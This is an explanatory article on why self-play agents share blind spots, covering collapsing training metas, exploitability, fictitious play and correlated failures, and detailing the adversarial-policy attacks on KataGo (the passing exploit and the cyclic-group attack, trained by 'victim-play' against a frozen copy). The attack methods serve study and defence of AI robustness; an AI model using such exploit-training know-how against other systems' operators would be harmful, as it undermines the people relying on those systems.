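# Shared weaknesses in AI agents trained on the same narrow range of strategies

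## What happens when agents in training settle on a few strategies?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In a game the reward also depends on the opponent, so developers need opponents for the agent, and they often let agents play each other. The agents then practise only against the strategies the group uses, and all of them may be weak against a strategy that none of them uses. Even very strong players can have weaknesses of this kind. For example, Go programs far above human level have lost to an attacker that ordinary amateurs can beat.

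### Opponents as training data

In self-play, an agent trains against itself or its earlier versions. IBM's TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in 1992, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces the method from there through Go, chess, poker and video games. In co-training, two or more agents train at the same time, and each learns by playing against the others.

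Under both methods the opponents are the training data. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook, describes self-play methods as ones that "teach themselves which examples to learn from". An image classifier learns from a fixed set of pictures that somebody chose. A self-play agent learns from games, and the positions that come up in those games depend on how the agent and its opponents currently play. Suppose the opponents use strategies 1 to K with frequencies p₁ to p_K. Training pushes the agent to raise its average payoff,

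p₁·u(1) + p₂·u(2) + … + p_K·u(K),

where u(k) is the agent's expected result against strategy k. If nobody plays strategy k, its frequency is zero, the term drops out, and the agent's reply to that strategy has no effect on its score. The reply may still be good, since skill against one opponent often carries over to another. Training just gives no assurance of it.

Agents that learn together adapt narrowly to each other. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) paired agents from one training run with counterparts from a separate run of the same training. In a simple grid game, agents earned 34.2% less reward with the new counterparts, although the game was unchanged.

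Players of competitive video games call the strategies in fashion the "meta". *Metagaming and metagames in Esports* (Kokkinakis, York and Patra, 2021) defines it as a playing strategy that players perceive as optimal or dominant and that is popular at a given time. Players can misjudge a strategy, so a meta can be popular without being optimal. By extension, the training meta is the set of strategies that a group of agents in training commonly use. The term is informal and differs from the "meta-game" of game theory, a formal model in which each player picks a whole strategy from a list instead of a single move.

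A training meta collapses when it narrows to a few strategies, so that agents no longer meet the others in training. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), about the company's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, explains how this can happen. The program began with a varied repertoire copied from human games. Some of those strategies are easier to improve by trial and error than others, so early training favours them. The harder ones get less practice and win less, so the program uses them even less. A sound strategy can disappear this way because it was slow to learn. DeepMind's remedy was a league, a stored population of opponents that includes some used only to find flaws.

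DeepMind sketched its explanation without measurements, but a recent experiment with a cooperative game provides some. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) used Overcooked, in which two chefs load onions into a pot, cook them and deliver the soup. They first trained partners by self-play, and fetching and loading onions made up about 80% of what these pairs did. They then trained a new agent to work with these partners. When paired with four unfamiliar partners, the new agent never loaded an onion, because its partners in training had always done it. Two of the four unfamiliar partners only plate and serve, and with them the team scored zero in all five repetitions of the experiment.

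### Best responses and exploitability

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but paper beats rock. This kind of cycle is called non-transitivity, and it means that the strategies can't be ranked from best to worst. It can also keep simple self-play from making progress. If each new agent is trained to beat the last, an agent that plays rock is followed by one that plays paper, then one that plays scissors, then one that plays rock again. Each agent beats its predecessor, but there is no overall improvement.

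A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent or mixture of opponents. If an agent plays rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10%, the best response is to always play paper. Paper beats rock, draws with paper and loses to scissors, so with a win worth 1 and a loss −1, it earns an average of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per game. Always playing rock would earn 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and always playing scissors would earn 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3.

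An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other, so that neither player gains by switching alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the same average result, known as the value of the game. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and its only equilibrium has both players choosing each move one third of the time. Exploitability is how much a best response gains against an agent beyond that value:

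exploitability = (opponent's result with a best response) − (opponent's result under perfect play).

| Agent's mix of rock, paper, scissors | Opponent plays rock | Opponent plays paper | Opponent plays scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| one third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the middle row is the best response to the agent in the top row. It beats that agent comfortably but is twice as exploitable. Training against a fixed opponent rewards only beating that opponent, so the agent may become easier for other opponents to exploit.

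When agents in training settle on a few strategies, games among them don't show how they would do against the strategies that have dropped out. Suppose a group of agents playing rock-paper-scissors has stopped using scissors, and half of them now play rock and half play paper. An agent that always plays paper wins half its games against this group and draws the rest. By every measure available inside the group it is the best player, but it is as exploitable as the game allows, because an opponent playing scissors would beat it every time.

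Nobody can compute an exact best response in a game the size of Go or StarCraft, so researchers estimate exploitability by training a new opponent against the finished agent. That opponent's gain is a lower bound, because a better opponent might gain more. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to test agents for two-player Atari games. Ding points out that, outside poker, a large share of the celebrated systems earned their reputation against fixed programs, average human players, or experts over a few games. None of these opponents studies the agent and adapts to it.

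### When narrow play is harmless

Two perfect players of noughts and crosses draw every game and use only a small part of what the rules permit. In a two-player zero-sum game, this convergence to perfect play does no harm, because an opponent cannot exploit an agent at equilibrium, however monotonous its games look. But convergence and collapse look similar from the outside. Two agents may play flawlessly against each other and still be unable to handle positions that neither would allow. Lanctot and colleagues raise this as a flaw of training only against equilibrium opponents, because the resulting agents cannot generalise to parts of the game that equilibrium play never reaches. Testing therefore has to include an opponent that deliberately steers the game into those parts.

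The guarantee also holds only for zero-sum games. In another game that Teiletche and colleagues used, two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. A pair that always meets at the western landmark plays perfectly, but either agent will fail with a partner that goes east.

An agent's outputs can lack variety even if it hasn't lost the ability to deal with any situation. For example, a Go program may open every game in the same corner of the board, or a language model may repeat a favorite phrase. Varied behavior also doesn't always mean varied strategies. If two chefs take different routes around the kitchen but both only carry onions, their recorded movements differ, but a third chef learns the same thing from each. When Teiletche and colleagues added earlier, weaker versions of the self-play partners to the training group, they tripled the number of partners but added no new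 strategy, and the score with the two plate-and-serve partners stayed at zero.

The entropy of a group's average behaviour, a standard measure of unpredictability, is the sum of the randomness within each agent and the disagreement between agents. A group of three agents that each pick rock, paper or scissors at random has the same entropy as a group in which one agent always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. Only the second group lets a learner practise recognising and beating an agent that always plays rock.

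### Blind spots that several agents share

A blind spot is a kind of situation in which an otherwise strong agent fails badly, usually one it rarely or never encountered in training. Scissors is the blind spot of the agent that always plays paper. If two developers each train an agent against the same group of rock and paper players, both agents will end up playing paper and losing to scissors, and using one to check the other would not reveal this weakness.

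Correlated blind spots are blind spots that several agents share more often than independent failures would produce. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, give a formula that fits. They were studying job applicants whom every employer's screening software rejects, but the arithmetic is general:

ratio = (share of cases in which all the agents fail) ÷ (product of their separate failure rates).

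The ratio is 1 when agents fail independently and higher when they share failures. If two agents each fail independently in 10% of cases, they should fail together in 1% of all cases. If they fail in exactly the same cases, the joint rate is 10%, which is ten times the rate expected from independent failures, so the ratio is 10.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports failure rates for two agents built on the same language model. One failed 39.4% of its assigned missions and the other 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%, a ratio of about 2.5. With failure rates this high, the ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.394, or about 2.54, so these agents were close to the maximum and could not have reached the 10 of the invented example. For the same reason, ratios from experiments with different failure rates are not comparable.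 Some of the overlap may have come from handovers, since in one of the arrangements the first agent passed its work to the second, and a bad handover can make both fail. The link was weaker but still strong between agents from different vendors working in parallel. The odds that one failed were about 18 times higher on missions where the other had failed.

### Shared data or a shared recipe

A ratio above 1 can have several causes, and the simplest is that some cases are hard for everybody. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-interception program without talking to each other, and the programs failed together far more often than chance allows. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 of the resulting programs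 on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Many of the failures occurred because programs made the same geometry mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. Difficulty probably explains much of this overlap, but Ron and colleagues could not rule out other causes, including overlapping training text and related models.

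Difficulty is therefore the baseline, and two more specific causes compete to explain whatever exceeds it.

If agents all practise against the same opponents or learn from the same examples, anything missing from that material is missing from all of their training. Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people. Sharing a pretrained model, which developers then adapt to their own tasks, gave mixed results. Training only a thin final layer on top of the model led to more uniform failures than adjusting the whole model.

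Agents may also share the same learning algorithm, kind of neural network, reward, and game. Separate training runs with the same setup can produce the same weakness even if they exchange no games. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that diverse models are possible in theory, but that standard training methods often fail to produce them unless someone intervenes.

Evidence for a shared recipe is easy to misread, as the self-play partners of Teiletche and colleagues show. The researchers trained them in groups of four, each from its own random starting point and with no opponents in common. In the landmark game, a group covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, close to the 2.7 expected if four agents picked landmarks at random. The researchers describe this as collapse, but it is no sign that the recipe favours any landmark. In Overcooked, however, all twenty self-play partners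 leaned towards onions, and serving soup made up 0% of each partner's recorded actions, after rounding. Chance does not produce that, and the partners had no shared opponents, so the likely cause is the recipe together with the game it was applied to.

In self-play, the training recipe also generates the data, including the opponents, so it is hard to tell whether a shared weakness comes from the opponents or the recipe. Separating the two causes requires agents that share one but not the other. If the opponents are the cause, a developer should be able to expose the weakness, and help train it away, with a fresh set from elsewhere. If the recipe is the cause, new opponents produced by the same recipe will probably have the same weakness.

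## How does a gap in training become a weakness that many agents share?

A self-play agent trains on only a tiny fraction of the positions in a large game, so its training always has gaps. A gap becomes a weakness when the agent misjudges the positions it missed. Other agents share the weakness if they learned from the same games, or if their separate training missed the same positions.

### Agents learn from the positions they reach

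Most of the systems in this section follow AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network has two outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability, and the value estimates who will win. Before each move, a search tries out continuations, using the policy to choose which to explore and the value to score the resulting positions. After a self-play game, training shifts the policy towards the moves the search favoured and the value towards the actual result.

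Both corrections apply to positions reached in the game. For other positions, the network's output is an untested extrapolation, although it looks like any other number. Search also examines positions that the players never reach, and Plaat credits it, along with the very high number of games, with widening the range of positions covered. But search scores those positions with the same network and mostly follows lines that the policy already favours.

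The extrapolation can be badly wrong. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go*, examined puzzles about whether a group of stones can escape capture. One puzzle requires a rare manoeuvre in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones and then captures in return. On a scale from −1 (lost) to 1 (won), the network gave White 0.99 in a position that Black wins, though the search eventually found the right answer. Shih and colleagues suggest that such patterns were too rare in the training data, but they did not count how often the patterns appeared. An amateur player had also picked the puzzles partly for their unusual patterns.

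Adding the missing positions to training is a better test. To prove that one side wins a game, a program must find an answer to every move by the other side, including moves that no good player would make. Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) point out in *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* that self-play does not cover these poor moves. They trained a network by self-play on a small variant of Go and used it to guide proofs for 16 openings. When they let the network keep training on positions from the proof in progress, the proofs took 23.54% of the time they took without this extra training. *Diversifying AI* (2023) found that an AlphaZero agent failed on unusual chess puzzles and did better once some of its self-play games started from the puzzle positions.

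Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, compared several ways of choosing the starting positions. Their agent for Go on a 9×9 board already won 69.3% of its games against a version of KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs. They continued its training for 40 rounds in three ways:

| Where the further self-play games started | Win rate against KataGo |
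|---|---|
| Always from the empty board | 70.2% |
| Often from past positions picked at random | 69.2% |
| Often from positions where the agent's estimates had differed most from the result | 78.2% |

Ordinary self-play had stopped correcting the agent's remaining mistakes, and randomly varying the starting positions didn't help. But the win rates measure general strength, so they don't show whether the agent had one large blind spot or many small ones.

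### How a strategy's positions disappear

Training makes an agent less likely to use strategies that lose. If a strategy needs several unusual moves in a row, the positions it leads to disappear much faster than the moves do. Suppose a plan takes four such moves and the agent plays each with a probability of 5%. The plan then appears in about 6 games per million. If early losses halve each probability, the plan becomes sixteen times rarer and appears in about 0.4 games per million.

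This is harmless if the plan is bad, but a sound plan that is slow to learn can disappear in the same way. The opponent's mistakes also distort the early results. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style agents on Connect Four, where a solver can compute the correct result of any position. The player to move won from 14.4% of the positions it should have lost, because the opponent failed to exploit the advantage. In training, such a game pushes the value estimate in the wrong direction.

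By the time the agent is strong enough to use the plan properly, or to punish it, the plan no longer appears in its games. The policy gives the plan's first move a low probability, so the search rarely explores it and few new results correct the estimate. A second agent that trains against the first, or learns from its recorded games, won't encounter the positions the plan leads to either, unless its own exploration reaches them.

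Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove that learning from a fixed set of games can leave a harmful gap in an agent's training even when the recorded play is perfect. In their example, the first player chooses A or B and wants a high payoff, while the second chooses X or Y and wants a low one. The agent has to work out which of two games it is playing.

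| Moves | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, X | 0.25 | 0.25 | yes |
| A, Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| B, X | 0 | 1 | no |
| B, Y | 0.75 | 0.75 | yes |

Perfect players choose A and X in game 1, and B and Y in game 2. The data include both of these pairs but leave out B against X, the only pair on which the games differ, so the agent cannot tell from more data of the same kind which game the data came from. Whatever strategies the agent picks for the two players, their exploitabilities add up to at least 0.25 in one of the games.

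Cui and Du show that an agent learning from fixed data is guaranteed to find an equilibrium only if the data cover each player's equilibrium strategy against everything the opponent could do instead, including bad moves. A self-play agent is better off because it can collect more data, but it has to try a missing move to learn about it.

### Why fictitious play converges

Fictitious play, which Brown introduced in 1951, is an idealised form of training that does not leave such gaps. In each round, each player plays the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves. Robinson proved the same year that the players' average strategies approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, so their exploitability shrinks towards zero.

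Rock-paper-scissors shows how this avoids the endless cycle of simple self-play. Suppose both players of fictitious play start with rock. They switch to paper and play it until there is enough paper in the record to make scissors the best response. They then need a longer run of scissors before rock becomes the best response, and the next run of rock is longer still. But the record grows faster than the runs, so each run shifts the average less than the one before, and the shares of rock, paper and scissors each settle towards one third. As long as the average has a weakness, the best response exploits it and is added to the record, which the other player then responds to.

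The proof relies on assumptions that don't hold in practical self-play. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) points out that players in the classical theory know all the payoffs. A player can therefore calculate what scissors would earn without playing it, which amounts to perfect exploration. A practical agent has to try a strategy, usually many times, to learn how much it earns.

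Fictitious play also selects the exact best response from all possible strategies. Reinforcement learning improves the current strategy in small steps, so it can miss a much better response that would require playing very differently.

The record also keeps every round and gives the first as much weight as the latest. Many self-play systems instead train against the current agent or a few recent versions, so they can lose skill against older strategies, as DeepMind measured in StarCraft.

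Finally, it is the average strategy that converges, so a developer who keeps only the newest agent has a best response to past play, which can be easy to exploit.

Fictitious self-play adapts the method to games with many successive moves, and *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists it among the method's descendants. A version with neural networks trains one part of the agent to find best responses and another to imitate the average of the agent's past play. Both parts are approximations, so Robinson's proof doesn't directly apply.

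Even with every assumption met, convergence can be very slow. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium, measured as the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten moves per player in which it shrinks only as 1/t^(1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that the exponent can be arbitrarily small. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 moves per player in which the distance shrinks as 1/t^(1/k). Cutting the distance to a tenth takes about 100 times as many rounds when k is 2, and about 10,000 times as many when k is 4, although that game has only 20 moves per player. These games are built to be difficult, and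 Karlin's rate does hold for rock-paper-scissors. Outside zero-sum games, the averages may never settle, as in a game with three moves per player that Shapley found in 1963.

### Ten agents and one rare position

If a type of position appears once per training run on average, some runs will contain it several times and others not at all. If the appearances are rare and independent, the probability that a run contains none is e^(−m), where m is the average number per run. For m = 1, this is about 37%.

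If ten agents train in independent runs, the chance that all of them miss the position is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. If they instead learn from one shared set of games the size of a single run, the chance is 37%, because they all miss the position whenever that set lacks it.

| Average appearances per run | One run misses it | Ten independent runs all miss it | Ten agents sharing one run's games all miss it |
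|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.005% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 90% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% | 99% |

If the position appears an average of once per run, an average of 3.7 agents out of ten will miss it, whether they train in independent runs or on shared games. With independent runs, at least one agent has almost always met the position and might expose the weakness in the others. With shared games, either all ten have met it or none has, and if none has, games among them are unlikely to reveal the weakness.

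In real training, a single encounter with a position is rarely enough to learn from, and an agent may judge a position correctly without having seen it. Appearances of a position also cluster, because an agent that finds a useful position tends to return to it. For the same average number of appearances per run, clustering makes a run more likely to miss the position completely.

The bottom row of the table shows how a shared recipe can have the same effect as shared games. If the learning algorithm steers every run away from a position, so that it turns up an average of only 0.01 times per run, ten agents with no games in common will still all miss it 90% of the time. Their misses are independent for that one position, but correlated across positions because the same positions are rare in every run. Suppose that half of all position types turn up an average of 0.01 times per run and the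 other half three times. One agent misses 52% of the types. Two agents with no games in common both miss 49%, which is 1.8 times the 27% expected if their misses were uncorrelated across types.

### The same failure without shared games

A training recipe can also produce agents that fail in positions they encounter frequently. Researchers can check this in small games, where a solver can compute the right moves.

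In Chomp, two players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. Kong and colleagues trained three AlphaZero-style agents for each board size, from different random starting points. Each agent trained for ten rounds of 700 self-play games. The researchers then compared the agents' moves with the solver's wherever a winning move existed, both in 60 complete games per board and in a few dozen positions reached by random play. They repeated the experiment with the solver's answers added to the training targets.

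| Board and training | Correct moves in complete games | Correct moves from random positions |
|---|---|---|
| 9×10, self-play only | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| 9×10, with solver's answers | 94.8% | 100% |
| 10×11, self-play only | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| 10×11, with solver's answers | 100% | 82.9% |

When trained only by self-play, the three agents began all 60 games on each board with a wrong move. They shared this failure even though they shared no games. Training games start from the full board, so the agents had seen the position. But only two of the 90 possible first moves win on the smaller board, and only one of 110 on the larger, so the difficulty of the problem could by itself explain the shared failure.

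On square boards, agents trained with the same recipe found the winning move every time in the games that Kong and colleagues traced. The solution on these boards is simply to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one and then mirror the opponent. No such rule is available on the other boards.

Training with the solver's answers raised accuracy without any change to the network's design or the search, so the network was capable of better play. A weak learning signal from self-play is a plausible cause of the failures. There was also an example of a coverage gap on the 10×11 board. The agents trained with the solver's answers played all 60 complete games perfectly but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play may never reach those positions. The sample is small, and ten rounds is a short training run, so longer training might close some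 gaps.

In Nim, the design of the network seems to be the obstacle. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find the right move, a player writes the heap sizes in binary, one above the other, and leaves an even number of 1s in every column. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) tested AlphaZero-style agents trained on this game. The value output picked the right winner in about 90% of positions with five heaps, just over 60% with six, and about half with seven, which is no better than guessing.

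Strong results can hide such failures. Zhou and Riis call an agent a champion if it gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in any position that can arise. Their five-heap agent gave the winning first move a probability of 97.9%. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, where the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine, it gave 97.4% to taking eight. The search did not find the right move even after more than 4 million steps, because the policy kept directing it toward other moves.

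Odd-or-even rules are hard for neural networks because changing a single counter can reverse the answer, so part of the position gives no information about it. Zhou and Riis tested this explanation with two control experiments using five heaps. In one, replacing the network with tables that store a separate entry for each position roughly doubled the policy's accuracy. In the other, they gave each player separate heaps, so that odd and even no longer mattered, and the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds.

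Both controls point to the network more than to a lack of exploration. But the tables became more accurate as training visited more positions, so coverage still mattered. Zhou and Riis did not run the controls with seven heaps, where the network did worst. If the network is the cause, every agent with this design will struggle at large games of Nim, and training against new opponents won't help. But the agents won't necessarily make the same mistakes. Two agents that are guessing will often go wrong in different positions, so an opponent who has learned to beat one may have to start again with the other.

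In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) tested whether an attack on one self-play agent also works on others. The attacker learns which of the victim's legal moves to delete. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and two possible actions, victims averaged about −0.02 per hand without the attack. Kujur developed an attack against one agent and applied it unchanged to new agents trained from other random seeds. These new agents averaged −1.032, compared with −0.872 for agents that each faced an attack trained against them.

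The attack transferred fully to the new agents, but this is weak evidence of a shared blind spot, because an agent without choices will lose however it was trained. The victim has only six decision points in Kuhn poker, with two options at each, so deleting one option leaves no choice at that point. When Kujur deleted a random option at all six points, victims lost 0.92 per hand, almost as much as the 0.98 they lost to the learned attack. The new agents had also played 10,000 hands under the attack, so they did not lose for lack of practice.

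In a larger poker game with 5,531 decision points, the learned attack did 4.8 times as much damage as random deletion, so it mattered which moves were deleted. But Kujur tested transfer between seeds only in Kuhn poker. To show that separately trained agents share a blind spot, an attacker has to beat them with legal moves, without changing the rules.

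## How did a weak strategy beat superhuman Go programs?

An adversarial policy is an agent that learns only to beat one particular opponent, called the victim, within the rules of the game. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained such agents against simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained by self-play against older versions of its opponent for at least 680 million time steps, while the adversary trained as a blocker for 20 million. The adversary never learned to stand up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without touching it. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

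To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by feeding the runner a fixed value in place of the blocker's position. The blind runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, but it did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. So the adversary won by influencing what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone was not enough. The adversary had found particular postures that made the runner fall.

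These victims may have been weak. Nobody had compared the robots with people, and a runner with poor balance might fall after a small error. Attacks also worked much less well on four-legged robots than on humanoids. A very strong self-play agent might still have encountered and fixed such weaknesses in training.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this hope on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo's strength depends on its visits, the number of positions it searches before each move. With no search, its network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it overtakes the best humans at around 128 visits, and that at 512 visits it is more than 600 Elo points above the top human, enough to win about 97% of games.

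### Training against a frozen opponent

The attackers could show KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they did not use its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this kind of access. The copy was also frozen, so it did not learn during the attack. This makes the attacker's task much easier because the opponent's replies become a fixed part of the environment, which turns the two-player game into a learning problem for one player.

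Wang and colleagues call their method victim-play. It resembles AlphaZero's training, except that the adversary plays against KataGo instead of against itself. The adversary learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, because learning from KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

The search also had to change. In an ordinary AlphaZero-style search, the program explores the move with the highest total of

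average value + α × policy probability × √N ÷ (1 + n),

where N is the number of positions already searched beyond the current one, n is the number searched through that particular move, and α sets the weight on exploration. On the opponent's turns, the program applies the same rule from the other side, using its own network to judge what the opponent would want. This makes sense in self-play, where the opponent has the same network. But it would hide the best traps from an adversary. If a trap works only because the victim misjudges it, a search that expects good replies will dismiss it.

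The adversary's search therefore draws KataGo's moves from KataGo's policy output and uses the rule above only for the adversary's turns. The policy output predicts how KataGo would play without search, so this method underestimates KataGo when it does search. A more exact version, which Wang and colleagues used only in some tests, runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's simulated turns. This multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

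An adversary that starts from random weights loses almost every game against a strong program, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims. KataGo's developers publish its old versions, so the adversary could begin with an early one and move on whenever it won more than half its games. In the longer of two training runs, it worked through eleven versions that played without search. It then played the last of these with search added, starting at 2 visits per move and doubling up to 131,072. The adversary had to win 75% of games before each increase.

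### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, normally 19×19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. The opponent captures the group by filling its last liberty. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the computer rules in these experiments, players score the points their stones occupy plus the points in any empty region that borders only their stones. White receives 6.5 extra points for moving second.

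At the end of a game, human players agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules remove a stone only if its capture is certain even when its owner moves many times in a row. An empty region that touches both colours counts for neither player, so a few weak stones can stop a player from scoring a large territory.

The first adversary exploited this rule. It secured one corner and scattered weak stones through the rest of the board. KataGo could easily have captured them, but it passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and its corner was worth more than everything KataGo could count. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search. Its training took 20.4 days of computing on one V100, a data-centre chip, which is at most 0.13% of the 15,881 or more days KataGo's training took.

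Many Go players were unimpressed, and several argued in *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that KataGo had lost on a technicality, since any human would have awarded it the game. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play. KataGo had also trained under various scoring rules, including the ones used in these games at least as often as any others, and its network receives the current rules as an input. It therefore made a real mistake under rules it had practised. One of the critics checked the definitions and withdrew the objection.

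But the attack depended on KataGo using very little search, and hardly anybody runs it that way. With 8 visits, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the same adversary, and with 32 or more the attack stopped working. In *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), Gleave, McLean and colleagues suggest that the flaw may have lasted for years because it doesn't matter under human rules. If people had been able to win this way, somebody might have noticed and fixed it.

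Wang and colleagues then wrote a patch that stops KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside its own secure territory. The passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a closed loop. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary started a small group in one quarter of the board that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a loop. From about move 74, the adversary slowly built a ring around the loop, trapping it between the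 ring and the small group inside.

This took more than a hundred moves, so KataGo had plenty of time to react. Until the adversary's move 189, a simple reply would have saved the loop and won the game by a huge margin. The Go expert on the team thought even someone who had played for only a few months might have found this reply. KataGo played elsewhere, and after move 189 nothing could save the loop.

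The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the matches below, which were against the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo's level | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | About a top-100 European player | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Far above the best humans | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Higher still | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Higher still | 50 | 72% |

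The last two rates come from few games, so the true rate at ten million visits could plausibly be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 80%.

These win rates give a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often, perfect play would average 0. The adversary averages 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95, at 4,096 visits and 0.44 at ten million.

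The cyclic attack works against both the patched and the original KataGo, though the adversary trained against the patched version. At 4,096 visits, it won 95.7% of games against the patched version and slightly more against the original. It was reasonable to suspect that the attack depended on the patch, because the patch did create a new weakness. In some positions passing is the only good move, and another adversary learned to steer the patched KataGo into them, but that adversary lost to the unpatched version.

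More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested it on ten positions where, with 1,600 visits, it had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But those positions came from an earlier, less trained adversary. As the training curriculum gave KataGo more search, the adversary learned to set traps that take more moves to close. In 25 of its earlier wins, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. In 25 wins by the final adversary against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. KataGo has to search further ahead to find these later captures, and the number of lines to check grows rapidly with each extra move.

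Ten million visits already take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues also tried one billion visits on five positions from games that KataGo had lost with one million visits. KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

The cyclic adversary took far more compute to train than the passing one. It used 2,223 V100-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, mostly to run KataGo's own search during the later stages of the curriculum. The adversary played about 1 million training games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. A version trained with roughly half the compute already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

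### What KataGo estimated while it was losing

In games that KataGo lost to the cyclic attack, its estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then dropped sharply, often one move before the capture. In some games, the estimate fluctuated widely before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

KataGo's high estimate of its chance of winning was wrong in two ways. While the loop could still escape, KataGo was ahead only if it defended, which it failed to do. Later, no defence could save the position, but the estimate stayed high for many more moves, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Anyone relying on the estimate to warn of a loss would have been warned too late. The same estimates also skewed the search.

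The loop itself seems to trigger the error. In one position from a real game, Wang and colleagues broke the loop by changing the colour of a single stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the best moves or the fate of any group, but many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently.

In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a post about the attack, KataGo's creator David Wu estimated that large loops whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. KataGo therefore got little practice at judging them in self-play, which fits the explanation that blind spots come from gaps in training. Rarity doesn't prove the cause, though, because the network's design could also make loops hard to judge.

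For the passing attack, there is better evidence that the problem was a lack of practice. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost 247, but after its last move in every game it estimated its chance of winning at over 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points one move before losing by 86. Just before the adversary's own last move, its value output predicted that it would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%. The adversary has a much smaller network of the same general type, so networks of this type can judge these positions if they train on them.

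### Why the adversary loses to beginners

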